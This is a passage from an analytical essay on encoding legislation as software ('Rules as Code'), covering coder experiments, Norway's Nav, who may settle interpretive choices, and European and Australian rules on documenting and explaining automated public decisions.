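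To find such errors, Witt et al. propose a separate legal review that moves from the text to its context in the Act, then to its purpose, and back to the text. They tested the encoded rules against selected case law, but only in a preliminary way. They stress that only the courts can give a conclusive reading, and that Australian courts cannot advise a development team in advance. Their article therefore provides much better evidence of how the versions differed than of how many provisions each participant encoded correctly.

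The participants recorded some of their doubts in the code. When a term needed human interpretation, they put an asterisk in its description, and one of them added that a reader would have to consult case law to decide what counts as "reporting news". This habit is useful and takes little effort, but it works only for doubts that the coder has noticed. Someone who merges "research" and "study" without considering whether they differ would have no reason to add an asterisk.

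### Reading the same clause with different aims

Anna Huggins and Joshua Buckley, two of the researchers from the copyright experiment, took part in a later project based at Queensland University of Technology that looked for reasons why trained coders choose different readings. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) describes how three legally trained coders encoded a 2019 Australian law together with the regulator's guide to it. The law requires companies that issue financial products to state which consumers each product is meant for. It mixes precise rules with discretionary clauses, and the guide explains how the regulator interprets them.

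The project borrowed three "mindsets" from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. A technocratic coder looks for a technological way to achieve the regulation's purpose, a coherentist wants the law to stay consistent and stable, and a regulatory instrumentalist asks whether a rule achieves its policy aim. When encoding the speed limit, the technocrat might ask what the car's sensors can detect, the coherentist how traffic law defines a single offence elsewhere, and the instrumentalist how many tickets would make the road safer. The three could therefore write different programs even if they all read the statute carefully.

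This explanation is plausible, but the project did not test it with an experiment comparing coders who worked under different mindsets. The coders used the mindsets to reflect on difficulties they had met. They were also among the article's authors, as were the founders of the company that took part in the commercially funded project. The article is most useful for distinguishing between choosing a plain reading after considering the alternatives and falling back on one by default. Burdon and colleagues think many encoding projects have defaulted to the plain reading.

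They define an interpretive ambiguity as a point where a plain reading of a clause gives no definite outcome. That definition seems too narrow given the speed-limit experiment, in which each programmer reached a definite outcome. A team that flagged only the clauses where its coder got stuck would have flagged nothing.

Burdon and colleagues cite a study by Allen and Saxon, as discussed by the legal scholar Kevin Ashley, in which the grammar of a two-sentence provision allowed 48 interpretations, some much stronger than others. Numbers get this large because independent ambiguities multiply. For example, four places with two readings each and one with three would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48. A team can list the five ambiguous places instead of writing out all 48 versions.

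### Adding a lawyer to the team

Researchers can count errors, as opposed to differences, only where the law has an accepted answer. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) uses a text that partly meets this condition, an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts a person still owes after bankruptcy. These include debts from embezzlement, child support and alimony. Student loans are also included, unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship" to the debtor and the debtor's dependants.

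Courts agree that whether bankruptcy cancels a debt must be decided separately for each debt. A debtor might owe medical bills, child support and a student loan. Bankruptcy can cancel the medical bills but not the child support, and whether it can cancel the student loan depends on hardship. A program that gives a single yes or no for all three must be wrong about at least one.

Courts disagree on how to decide whether a debtor faces "undue hardship". In most regions, debtors must prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. The federal appeal courts for the First and Eighth Circuits are more lenient and weigh all the circumstances. The right questions to ask the user therefore depend partly on where the case will be heard.

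Fifteen teams, with 25 people in total, worked on the task between April and December 2021. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with a second- or third-year law student. Each team had up to five hours to complete a warm-up exercise and then build a web tool that asked users about their situation and predicted whether the extract applied to them. The researchers recorded screens and conversations, saved the code every thirty seconds and tested the finished tools on hypothetical debtors with several debts.

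Even when a team included a law student, the tool usually gave incorrect legal advice and presented the law as stricter than it is. The participants did not recognise the errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified.

The recordings partly show how this happened. Computer scientists tended to find the task simple and spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. The computer scientists searched for words from the statute without specifying bankruptcy law. One looked up "dependents", found the tax law definition and stopped there, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently. Several teams concluded that people who had committed fraud could escape their debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it as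 what the text appeared to mean.

The tools tended to err towards strictness, so comparing them with one another would not have exposed the error. If ten teams all adopt the same harsh standard, they agree perfectly and all mislead the user. Escher and colleagues detected the error by comparing the tools with the law as courts apply it.

The study is weaker evidence about how a public authority's own team would perform. The researchers say their conditions were more like those of small non-profit projects and hackathons, where people build something within hours, than those of a company with a large budget and years of experience. The teams finished in about three hours on average, including the warm-up, whereas Nav's lawyers needed two hours just to identify the data for ten conditions. The legal experts were students, and six mixed teams are too few to estimate how much a lawyer helps.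 The study does undermine the assumption that adding a lawyer to the team is enough. Escher and colleagues found that the two professions approached the statute differently and had no method for combining the two approaches.

### Language models as drafters

A development team can now also ask a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to draft the rules. In the experiments above, people did all the encoding, mostly before such models were in wide use. The results therefore do not show how often a model would make errors when drafting rules from a statute, or whether it would state the choices it made. A model's drafts must still resolve the same questions about vague terms, dates and missing facts, and the methods of the experiments can be applied to them.

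Under the invented supplement statute, Dina could receive 60, 180 or 240 euros, depending on the interpretation. A tester could ask a model for the rules and a list of every interpretive choice in them, and then run Dina's case. A result of 180 euros means the rules calculate month by month and count holiday pay as income. If the list does not mention holiday pay, the model has made a choice without stating it. A result of 240 euros fits two readings, so the tester needs another applicant to tell them apart, for instance one with no holiday pay and monthly earnings of 900, 2,400 and 1,200 euros. This person receives 180 euros under the month-by-month method and nothing under averaging.

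The tester should repeat the request many times with the same wording and then vary the wording, because the instruction mattered so much in the speed-limit experiment. A lawyer should examine the provisions on which the drafts differ. Drafts that agree may still be wrong, because the model may be repeating the same mistake, just as coders who work from one agreed list of terms will all reproduce an error in it.

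Measuring an error rate also requires correct answers to compare the drafts with. For the settled part of the bankruptcy extract, a tester can count how often the drafts treat each debt separately. For "undue hardship", the tester can only record which court's standard each draft uses and whether the model's output mentions that there is another. Someone who knows the case law has to prepare these answers in advance. Asking the programmer whether the draft looks right would be a poor substitute, because participants in the bankruptcy study were confident in tools that gave wrong advice.

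## Who may settle an interpretive question during development

Each programmer who encoded the speed limit decided where one offence ends and the next begins, because the program had to specify this and nobody else had decided it. That is harmless in an experiment, but in an authority's system the decision applies to everyone the rule covers, so it matters whether whoever made it had the power to.

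Schartum mentions a statute that uses the word "week" to describe a benefit without stating how many days a week has. Suppose the benefit is 700 euros a week and a claimant qualifies from Monday to Friday. If the developer assumes a seven-day week, the claimant gets five sevenths, or 500 euros. A six-day week gives her 583 euros, and a five-day working week gives her the full 700.

A developer who picks one of these readings settles the matter for every claimant, as a ministry would by fixing the number of days in a regulation. The ministry would need authority from parliament and would normally have to consult the people affected and publish the text, whereas the developer can make the choice during ordinary work without telling anyone outside the team.

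### Hidden legislation

Schartum calls such choices "hidden" quasi-legislation, because only a few insiders can recognise and understand them. The public can follow a law through parliament and read the proposals, arguments and conclusions. But when a Norwegian agency turns that law into a program, a project team of agency staff and outside experts usually does the work, and outsiders learn nothing about the legal content unless the agency documents it. Schartum thinks the team's work, though formally only an application of the law, may have more in common with legislation, since it lays down precise rules that determine future cases. These rules determine more as the agency automates more of the process.

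The team's encoded reading affects as many people as a regulation would, but it does not have the same legal force. Courts must apply a valid regulation, whereas they can reject an encoded reading as a wrong interpretation of the statute. This difference has little practical effect for someone who never goes to court.

American administrative law protects people through public notice and comment when an agency makes a general rule, and through individual notice and a hearing when it decides a person's case. The American law professor Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that an automated system makes the rule and decides the case at once, so people may end up with neither protection. Her main example is Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 rules incorrectly between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule refused medical cover to patients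 with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained.

The Colorado figure counts rules, so it doesn't show how many people were affected or what share of all rules were wrong. It is also better evidence of error than of hidden legislation. An income limit that appears in no law is a mistake, which a lawyer can find by comparing the rule with the statute. The length of a week is harder to settle, because a lawyer could defend more than one answer and someone must choose between them.

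Schartum discusses three ways to bring such choices into the open. The agency could document and publish the readings behind its system and leave courts free to prefer others. Parliament could empower the agency to adopt the readings as binding regulations after a public review. If the agency proposed to take people's addresses from the population register, for example, those affected could object that the register is updated too slowly, and the ministry could make the final decision. Or parliament could deal with the technical and organisational questions while drafting the law. The idea of drafting with computers in mind dates from the 1970s, but Schartum notes that it has never been a high priority.

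What an appellant has to argue depends on whether a reading has only been published or has been adopted as a regulation. If the housing authority only publishes its reading of "lives alone", Anna can argue that the statute means something else. If the ministry has adopted the same reading as a regulation under a valid power, she has to show that the regulation goes beyond that power, which is usually much harder. The public does, however, have more say before a regulation is adopted than before a reading is published.

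### The Norwegian ministry's limit

In the bill for Norway's new Public Administration Act, the Ministry of Justice wrote that an authority developing a system may not interpret or supplement the law in a way that amounts in substance to a regulation, unless it has the power to make such regulations. An authority with that power must follow the Act's procedure for preparing and adopting them. Parliament passed the Act on 20 June 2025, but it was not yet in force in May 2026.

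The ministry made this point while discussing a new duty to document the legal content of automated systems. Sivilombudet, the parliamentary ombudsman, quoted it in the 2025 consultation response and asked the ministry to include it in the planned regulation on when an authority may automate a rule. A developer checking whether automation was allowed would then see the limit early enough to change the law or obtain the necessary power. The ombudsman also wanted to reduce the risk that an authority would settle the meaning of an ambiguous rule during development without a proper inquiry.

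It is hard to tell when a reading amounts in substance to a regulation. In Norwegian law, a regulation is broadly a decision about the rights or duties of an indefinite number of people. Almost every encoded rule fits that description, so if the number of people affected were the only test, an authority could hardly encode anything without first adopting a regulation. A more workable test is whether the team states what the legal sources already require or adds something they leave open. Encoding the Supreme Court's reading of the sick-pay condition adds nothing, but deciding that a week has five days probably does, unless the statute's purpose or history supplies the answer.

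The new Act separately prohibits an authority from automating a decision if the legal basis prevents it, for example because the statute presupposes that a person with professional knowledge will assess each case. The authority cannot override this prohibition through internal approval, although it may still be able to automate other parts of the decision.

An authority can also make mistakes when it does have a choice. McCann (2023), in *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State*, argues that an algorithm does not exercise discretion, but that automation can restrict the discretion that the legislature and the public expect officials to exercise. The Norwegian ministry's limit stops an authority from making rules beyond its powers, while McCann is concerned with rules that replace a judgement an official was supposed to make.

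Zajko (2024), in *Translating Law and Code in Government*, also writes about Canada and asks how automated decisions are tied to law and what happens when technology mediates their legal effects. To find out who chooses the interpretation behind those decisions, researchers have to attend the meetings where it is chosen, as they have done at Nav.

### What the researchers saw at Nav

Köhler-Olsen and colleagues studied Nav from autumn 2022 to December 2025. They held 23 interviews with 27 people, including senior managers, lawyers and developers, and wrote 76 observation notes between March 2023 and March 2024. Nav organises its software development in "product areas", whose teams combine several professions. Of the notes, 54 come from the area for work assessment allowance, which was building a new system from scratch, and 22 from the pensions area, which was struggling with old technology.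 The researchers also read annual reports, internal papers and outside evaluations. Nav's directorate funded the project but let them choose whom to interview.

The main finding on this point is that teams far down in the organisation both discussed and decided basic legal questions. These included whether a set of rules was suitable for automation at all, how much weight to give circulars and established practice, and what would happen to people who do not use digital services. The teams had no common method for deciding which questions to ask, in what order, or which level of the organisation should answer them. They had deadlines and needed answers even to questions of principle.

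Lawyers, not programmers, led the interpretation in the meetings on work assessment allowance, and the others asked questions. The lawyers started from the wording and then consulted related provisions, court and tribunal decisions, circulars and practice. If they could not agree with reasonable certainty, they passed the question to specialist lawyers in the directorate. This escalation depended on the lawyers noticing a doubt and being willing to stop. The observers thought these stops could leave the team slightly dispirited.

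The team discussed some questions without visibly settling them. Nav stops the allowance when a recipient does not send in the regular reports, and pays it later if it exempts the recipient retroactively. The team learned that the offices made these back payments without issuing a formal decision. Its lawyers thought one was necessary because the recipient might want to appeal how far back the payment went. Someone documented the problem, but when the discussion ended, the observer could not tell what the team would do about it. Köhler-Olsen and colleagues assume that the team followed it up. Even so, whether people receive a decision they can appeal is an important question to leave to a follow-up that nobody outside the team can see.

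Good cooperation was not enough either. The lawyers and developers working on the allowance trusted one another and took an interest in each other's work, but their analysis led to a proposal to divide tasks differently between local offices and central units, which would mean reorganising part of Nav. In pensions, lawyers who often worked alone had to approve changes to old systems without being sure the systems met the legal requirements. Developers could come to feel that the lawyers were defending an ideal standard mainly to protect themselves.

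Köhler-Olsen and colleagues add that close-knit, independent teams easily come to treat their own standards as generally valid. *Digitalised Government in the Anthropocene* (2025) raises a similar concern about professions. Well-known legal requirements are fairly easy to build into a system, but deeper legal principles are harder to include, especially if people without legal training heavily influence the work and bring in the norms of their own fields.

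Users' wishes can have the same effect. A senior manager at Nav recalled that recipients of the allowance had asked to receive it for longer periods so they could plan ahead, and that developers wanted to design the system accordingly. The limit on its duration rested on research suggesting that people who receive the allowance for longer find it almost impossible to return to work. The manager was a critic of the new way of working, so this account may be one-sided. But the researchers also conclude that users' wishes sometimes conflicted with the law and that systems made unlawful decisions as a result. They do not give a number, and a study of two product areas could not establish how common the problem is.

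### Short cycles and legal method

Since 2017 Nav has moved to agile development, in which a team builds, tests and releases small pieces of a system in cycles of typically one to four weeks and learns from users along the way. Before that, Nav mostly used the "waterfall" method, in which a project settles the requirements first and then programs and tests. An agile team can keep building while some choices are still open.

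One senior manager told the researchers that Nav's developers released an average of 1,400 changes a week, which was possible only if people made decisions as low down in the organisation as they could. The manager also made a good case that automation improves legal quality. When officials decide by hand, each local office can develop its own practice and its own mistakes, which are hard to find. A program cannot follow a hundred different practices, so automation forces Nav to resolve the differences. This means that people far down in the organisation were already settling legal questions before anyone wrote code.

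Managers on the other side told the researchers that specialist departments used to clarify the law before development began, and that Nav did not experiment with people's rights then. They argued that, strictly speaking, each release that affects the law needs legal approval, and that no legal department could review a system many times a week. A lawyer in one of the product areas said that developers wanted to know what was "good enough" for a first version, but that even a minimal version decides real cases once it is live, and Nav is responsible for deciding them correctly.

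Nav's leadership has treated the conflict as one of organisation, management and culture, not of principle. After a 2020 investigation into how Nav had wrongly applied residence requirements to people travelling within the European Economic Area, the directorate expanded its legal staff. It also appointed lawyers responsible for product areas, introduced tools for documenting compliance, and had senior managers follow the product areas through regular meetings. Other measures aimed to make the professions more curious about one another. In May 2025 a reorganisation brought the specialist departments and the product areas together, with the stated aim of merging them.

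Köhler-Olsen and colleagues think these reforms go in the right direction but doubt that legal method and agile development can merge, though they allow that a hybrid may emerge. They describe legal method as a linear process that moves from the rule to the facts to a conclusion and requires documented grounds. Agile development is iterative, and teams using it treat every result as provisional and try to keep documentation light. Where the two conflict, the researchers say, the law has to take precedence over agile development. Their observations ended more than a year before the 2025 reorganisation, so they cannot show whether it changed how teams settle legal questions.

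The researchers are right about which side has to give way, but their requirement that a team finish interpreting before it codes may set the deadline too early. In their own notes, teams reopen supposedly finished interpretations in later meetings about data. Encoding a provision is one way people discover that it has two readings. An unsettled reading cannot lawfully decide a real person's claim, but a team can rewrite a rule every day as long as it runs the rule only on invented or closed cases and someone with the authority approves the reading before release.

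The researchers accept that a team can leave out exceptions and special groups, such as students or people with occupational injuries, until the law on them is clear. But the part that goes live must deal completely with the type of case it covers, so it cannot test four of five conditions and leave the fifth for the next release.

Köhler-Olsen and colleagues propose fixed steps modelled on how an authority handles a case. Before development begins, the directorate should examine the purpose of the rules, the consequences of automation for the public and for staff, and the likelihood and seriousness of unlawful decisions. The researchers consider this work unsuitable for a development team. During development, the teams should return to these assessments regularly and document their reasons. The researchers also want each product area to have an established procedure for interpretive doubts,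 but they do not specify which doubts should go to which level.

### An order of escalation

The level at which an interpretive question is settled should depend on whether the choice affects anyone's outcome and how far the legal sources already answer the question. Technical difficulty is a poor guide, because a choice that takes one line of code, such as how many days count as a week, can still change an outcome.

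| Who settles the question | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The development team | No realistic applicant's outcome depends on the choice, or a binding source states the answer | Writing "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two |
| A responsible lawyer outside the team | Outcomes differ, but the legal sources support one reading clearly enough | Finding which statute's definition of "dependant" applies |
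| The head of the authority, in a published policy | The sources leave several defensible readings, or the statute gives the authority discretion | Using the population register as a starting point for whether someone lives alone |
| Parliament, or a body with the power to make regulations | The choice adds or changes a legal condition, or the statute requires a human assessment that the authority wants to remove | Accepting no evidence except the register |

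A development team should settle a question itself only if it has looked for an applicant whose outcome would depend on the answer and found none. Much of its work will pass this test, including laying out a form or naming a term. Ordering the rules may not, because the order can change the ground for refusal.

The lawyer should come from outside the development team because a lawyer inside it shares its deadlines and, in time, its assumptions. The lawyer must also be able to stop a release. This lawyer, or someone more senior, should settle conflicts between statute and practice, because resolving them is legal work. Norway's Supreme Court starts from the statute, but practice can influence the result if it is long-standing, consistent, clear and accessible, particularly if it favours private parties. If competent lawyers still disagree after examining the sources, the question should go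 to the head of the authority.

An authority publishes a policy to tell people which reading it has chosen, but the policy does not bind a court. Officials must be able to depart from it in an unusual case, so that the authority avoids the loss of discretion that McCann describes. Dina's holiday pay would be a question for such a policy if the purpose and history of the supplement statute supported both readings.

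A small difference in how the system applies Anna's household rule can change what power the authority needs. The system might treat the register as a starting point and send the case to an official when Anna objects that Bram has moved out or keeps his own household. The authority is then choosing a practical way to gather evidence, and a published policy is enough. If the system refuses her whatever she can prove, the authority has in effect replaced "lives alone" with a new condition, "has no other adult registered at the address". Under the Norwegian ministry's limit, the authority would need the power to make that condition.

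While a question is unresolved, the system can send the affected cases to officials. The team can then continue with the rest of the project and has less reason to guess the answer. This works only if the people concerned can reach an official. An online form that rejects incomplete applications would prevent that.

Escalation also takes time, and the top level is the slowest. People at Nav said that even simple clarifications of the rules took a long time, and they described the ministry as operational rather than strategic. A team with a deadline therefore has an incentive to decide that it can settle a question itself, so a lawyer should regularly check a sample of the choices that teams did not escalate. The workload depends on how many changes have legal significance. If one in a hundred of Nav's 1,400 weekly changes did, lawyers would have 14 to consider each week, which seems manageable.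 At one in ten, they would have 140, and Nav would have to employ more lawyers or release fewer changes.

An interpretation that a lawyer has approved can also become outdated, because a new judgment may overturn it years later or the legal standard may change gradually without any single judgment. Sivilombudet suggested that the ministry consider requiring regular reviews if authorities automate standards that change gradually, but doubted whether authorities would manage to keep the systems up to date. If they cannot, it is safer to leave those standards to officials.

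## What the law requires authorities to document and disclose

An approved interpretation is of little use to Anna if nobody wrote it down or if only the development team can open the note. Kristiansen (2026), in *Kan være uklart hvilke juridiske tolkninger Navs koding av regelverket bygger på*, reports that Nav's documentation can be inadequate and that it may be unclear which legal interpretations the code rests on. Knut Fossestøl, who led the research at Nav with Julia Köhler-Olsen, considers it crucial that the legal reasoning behind such code is sound and well documented.

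Most legislation on automated decisions gives people a right to some information about their own case, but leaves the authority to work out what records it must keep to provide that information. Norway has legislated on what the records must contain.

### Norway's duty to document legal content

Section 13 of Norway's new Public Administration Act requires an administrative body to "document the legal content of automated case processing systems" (*Act on the Procedures in Public Administration (Public Administration Act)*, Lovdata's English version, 2025). The body must also publish the documentation unless special considerations weigh against publication. The government may add details by regulation.

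The Act does not define "legal content". The Ministry of Justice explains in the bill, quoted in Sivilombudet's consultation response, that the duty mainly concerns how the authority has implemented the relevant legal sources in the system. The documentation can include the choices the authority made during development about interpretation, interpretive doubt and how to handle discretion.

For Anna's allowance, the authority would have to publish at least that its system treats "lives alone" as "no other adult in the register". It is less clear whether it would also have to disclose the team's doubts about lodgers. The ministry wrote that the documentation can include such choices, but not that it must, so an authority that is short of time might leave them out. If the authority merely restated its three rules in plain Norwegian, Anna would learn which test she had failed, but not that there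 had been another way to read the statute.

The regulation could settle this. Sivilombudet wants it to require authorities to document, at a minimum, how the system handles discretion and changing legal standards, which data it uses and where they come from, and how the authority resolved any interpretive doubt. It also wants the authority to state whether its reading rests on a power to make regulations. The Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen), in its *Innspill* (2025), asks for the legal sources, how the authority interpreted them, how it takes account of changes in them, and the types of facts to which it applies them. Both lists go further than a 2019 proposal quoted in slides from Universitetet i Oslo (2023). That proposal would have required bodies that automated the application of law to document their data types and sources, the processing rules they had derived from the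 law, and any changes to the system, but not their doubts about interpretation.

None of the three lists expressly includes the readings that the authority rejected or the name of whoever approved the one it chose. An appellant's lawyer would want both, because a reading is much easier to challenge when the authority has admitted that another was available, and the approver's name would help show whether a developer had decided a question that belonged to someone with the power to make regulations.

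Sivilombudet also suggests that the authority publish the documentation by the time the system goes live, keep it up to date, and make it readable for people who know nothing about software. Of these suggestions, the one about timing matters most for appeals, because if the authority publishes six months after launch, the first applicants will have missed their deadlines before they can read the rule that decided their cases.

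The ombudsman doubts that an authority can comply with section 13 at all when its system learns from data, because nobody knows during development which patterns will be decisive. An authority that uses hand-written rules does not have this problem.

The Act leaves its starting date to the King, which in practice means the government. *Ny forvaltningslov* (Pedersen, 2026), a presentation by the county governor's office in Agder, gives the year as 2027. The ministry invited comments on the regulation in September 2025, with a deadline of 24 October according to *Høring* (NIM, 2025), a response from Norway's human rights institution. The ministry was still investigating what the regulation should contain, so respondents proposed content instead of commenting on a draft.

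Until the Act takes effect, Norwegian authorities work under a 1967 act that has no special rules on automated decisions. Sivilombudet's *Veiledningshefte Digital forvaltning* (2024), a guide for everyone who builds or buys public IT systems, stresses that ordinary administrative law still applies in full when an authority digitalises its work.

### Permission, explanation and manual review

Section 13 belongs with the two sections before it, whose text appears in Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 119 (2024–2025)* (2025). Section 11 allows authorities to automate case processing as long as they still meet all the other procedural requirements. They also need specific legal authority for decisions covered by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which Norway applies although it is not an EU member. Article 22 covers decisions that are based solely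 on automated processing and have a legal effect on a person or affect them to a similar degree.

Norway's state housing bank, Husbanken, makes slightly more than 1.5 million individual decisions on housing benefit a year. In 2026 a majority of the responsible parliamentary committee supported a specific legal basis for fully automating these decisions, according to a committee report from Stortinget. The majority saw the bill mainly as a technical and legal tidying-up that would not change the benefit itself.

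Section 12 gives people subject to an Article 22 decision a right to an explanation and to a manual review. The authority must provide the explanation, and mention the right to a review, by the time it notifies them of an individual decision. The ministry thinks the explanation should state which facts the authority relied on, how it weighed them, if it did, and what determined the outcome. Sivilombudet suggests the authority might give part of the explanation by referring to the documentation published under section 13. In its letter to Anna, the authority could then state that the register listed Bram at her address and direct her to the page that sets out the household rule.

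The value of a manual review depends on what the reviewer may change. The ministry accepts that a review must be able to change the decision. If Bram is a lodger, a reviewer who applies the same household rule will confirm the refusal. Sivilombudet wants the regulation to specify the possible outcomes of a review. It would also help to specify that the reviewer may depart from the interpretation encoded in the system.

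Parliament's justice committee also widened the duty to prevent unfair treatment, according to Stortinget's *Innstilling fra justiskomiteen om Lov om saksbehandlingen i offentlig forvaltning (forvaltningsloven)*. The bill had required authorities to ensure that Article 22 decisions did not involve "discrimination". The committee replaced that word with a broader term for unjustified differences in treatment, so that the duty would also cover differences based on factors such as income or place of residence. A majority of the committee asked the government to evaluate the rules on automation within three years of their taking effect.

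### Why decision support falls outside many of these rights

Because section 12 depends on Article 22, Anna's rights vary with how the authority divides the work between its system and its officials:

- If the system refuses her application and no official assesses it, she has a right to an explanation and a manual review.
- If the system establishes that she does not live alone and an official deals with the rest, the justice committee considers that the right to an explanation still applies. The automated part is then central decision support, and the authority must state clearly which parts of the decision it automated.
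- If the system proposes a refusal, and an official investigates the case independently before deciding whether to follow the proposal, she probably has neither right.

Sivilombudet had raised decision support at the committee's hearing in April 2025. It does not dispute the committee's answer for the cases it covers, but objects that authorities also use such systems to draft proposals for decisions that officials then take, and use them for decisions that fall outside both Article 22 and the Act's definition of an individual decision. The Bar Association gives the example of a decision to start an inspection, which can matter a great deal to the person inspected. Sivilombudet would extend the right to an explanation to every decision and to decision support, but concedes that the Act probably does not allow the government to do this by regulation, so Parliament would have to amend it.

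Sivilombudet, the ombudsman, gives as its main reason that officials may adopt a system's proposal without looking into the case. One of its examples is a Nav system for predicting how long people would be on sick leave, which gave weight to their doctor's age. Sivilombudet thinks people would have discovered such problems much earlier if the systems had explained each recommendation. This argument is strongest for systems that find patterns in data, because in a rule-based system anyone who could read the rules would see a rule about the doctor's age.

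A better argument for extending the right to rule-based systems is that even a thorough human assessment can leave interpretive choices unchanged. Article 22 treats human involvement as the dividing line, which implies that a human assessment makes the special safeguards unnecessary. That is reasonable for errors of fact but much less so for interpretive choices.

Authorities must generally give reasons for individual decisions, whether or not they used a computer, and this narrows the gap. Section 13 also seems to cover decision support, because it applies to "automated case processing systems" and, under section 11, making decisions is only one part of case processing. Anna could therefore read the household rule on the authority's website even if she had no right to an explanation. But she would first have to know that a system had proposed the refusal, and section 12 would not require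 the authority to tell her.

In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A German credit agency had calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank had then refused to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By analogy, Article 22 may also apply when an official makes the final decision but in practice relies on the system's proposal. A single case file will rarely show whether officials do this. If they accepted 9,950 of 10,000 proposed refusals, that would be a reason to look closer, although one would expect the same rate if the system were nearly always right.

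### The logic involved in a decision

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years it was unclear how much this required. The Court of Justice gave its fullest answer on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated them as a poor risk. The customer wanted to know how the credit agency had reached that result.

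The court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so an organisation does not satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

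The case concerned a private company, but Article 15 also binds public authorities, unless legislation has validly restricted the right. For Anna, the kind of explanation the court suggested might be, "We would have granted the allowance if the register had listed no other adult at your address." This is short and accurate, and it tells her how the authority tested whether she "lives alone", so she can object to that test. It does not tell her why the authority chose the test or whether it considered lodgers, and the judgment does not clearly entitle her to know. The Article 15 right belongs only to the person whose data the authority used, so a tenants' association that suspects the same error in thousands of cases would need to find members willing to ask.

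The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under Article 22C of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, an organisation that takes a significant decision solely by automated means must give the person affected information about the decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in taking it, so the rule excludes real decision support, as its EU counterpart does. Article 22C does not specify that the information must cover how the law was interpreted, so an authority could plausibly comply by listing the facts and the result.

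### France's right to the rules and the source code

French law covers decision support much more clearly. An authority that bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing must tell the person so. On request, it must also disclose the rules behind the processing and how it applied them. A decree requires this disclosure to cover how far and in what way the processing contributed to the decision, the data and their sources, the parameters and any weights as applied to that person, and the operations the program performed. The duty to explain how far the processing contributed implies that the law also covers decisions with human involvement.

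French authorities with at least 50 staff, apart from small municipalities, must also publish the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision that lacks the required notice has been void. Source code is a public document that anyone can request, subject to exceptions. The commission on access to administrative documents took this view in 2015 about the program that calculates income tax, and parliament wrote it into law in 2016.

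If Anna lived in France, she could therefore obtain the household rule, and a programmer helping her could check in the code whether the system applied it. But the rules and the code show only what the authority decided. If a program rounds an allowance down every month, the code shows the rounding, perhaps with a comment, but the authority doesn't have to explain why it didn't round the annual total instead. French law is stronger than Norway's section 13 on what the system does, but section 13 could be stronger on why, provided the regulation requires authorities to disclose their doubts.

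### Austria's documented tests

Until 2026, a human had to approve every formal administrative decision in Austria. A new section 18a of the General Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities issue written decisions fully automatically, using hand-written rules or AI. Parliament's lower house passed it on 23 September 2026, and the upper house approved it on 8 October, according to APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). It takes effect after it is promulgated.

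The authority must retain a "determining influence" over the process. Under the bill published by Parlament Österreich, this requires at least sufficient technical traceability, a documented test phase before the system goes live, and the ability to intervene. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the authority must carry out continuing checks, which the explanatory notes describe as spot checks by officials. It must also publish the types of case it automates and the general information the GDPR requires.

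These conditions are more about whether the system works than about the interpretation of the law built into it. The trace of Anna's refusal is complete, so it might well satisfy the technical traceability requirement. The test phase might not reveal the problem either, because testers who share the team's reading of "lives alone" will expect the system to refuse a tenant with a lodger and will record the test as a success.

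Austria's bar, the Österreichischer Rechtsanwaltskammertag, complained that the draft did not make clear when an authority had achieved technical traceability or tested enough. The digital rights group epicenter.works traces the phrase "determining influence" to constitutional case law from 1987 on rule-based systems. Its *Beilage Offener Brief* argues that nobody can apply the test to large language models because no benchmark exists for passing it. This criticism is persuasive for language models. With hand-written rules, an authority can at least establish what the system will do in a given case, and the remaining weakness concerns how the law is interpreted.

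The law compensates with an unusually strong remedy. Within two weeks, the recipient of an automated decision can object without giving reasons. The decision then lapses, and a human must issue a new one. Automated penalty notices are an exception and remain subject to the older remedies. For a wrong register entry, objecting may be the quickest remedy in any of these countries. It is less certain to help against a wrong reading of the law, because the official who issues the new decision may share that reading.

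Germany permits a fully automated decision only if a law allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Austria's explanatory notes, by contrast, accept that an authority may automate even discretionary decisions, for instance if it has set out in a general instruction how it will exercise its discretion. Such an instruction would be worth publishing, since it would contain exactly the choices that the new section doesn't require anyone to document.

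Estonia first authorised automated decisions in individual statutes, such as those on tax, and its government has since proposed general rules for the Administrative Procedure Act.

### Australia after Robodebt

The royal commission that investigated Robodebt recommended in 2023 that Australia reform its law on automated government decisions. It wanted departments to explain on their websites, in plain language, how they use automation, and to make their business rules and algorithms available for independent experts to examine. Those experts could then have seen the income-averaging method and recognised the problem. The government accepted the recommendation and consulted on a general legal framework in late 2024.

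An amendment to the Privacy Act imposes a narrower duty from 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make with computer programs and what kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty includes programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so it covers much of the software that helps people make decisions. But it doesn't require enough detail. Under such a duty, the agency behind Robodebt could have disclosed that a program used income data to assess debts without mentioning that it averaged the income data.

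### When hand-written rules count as AI

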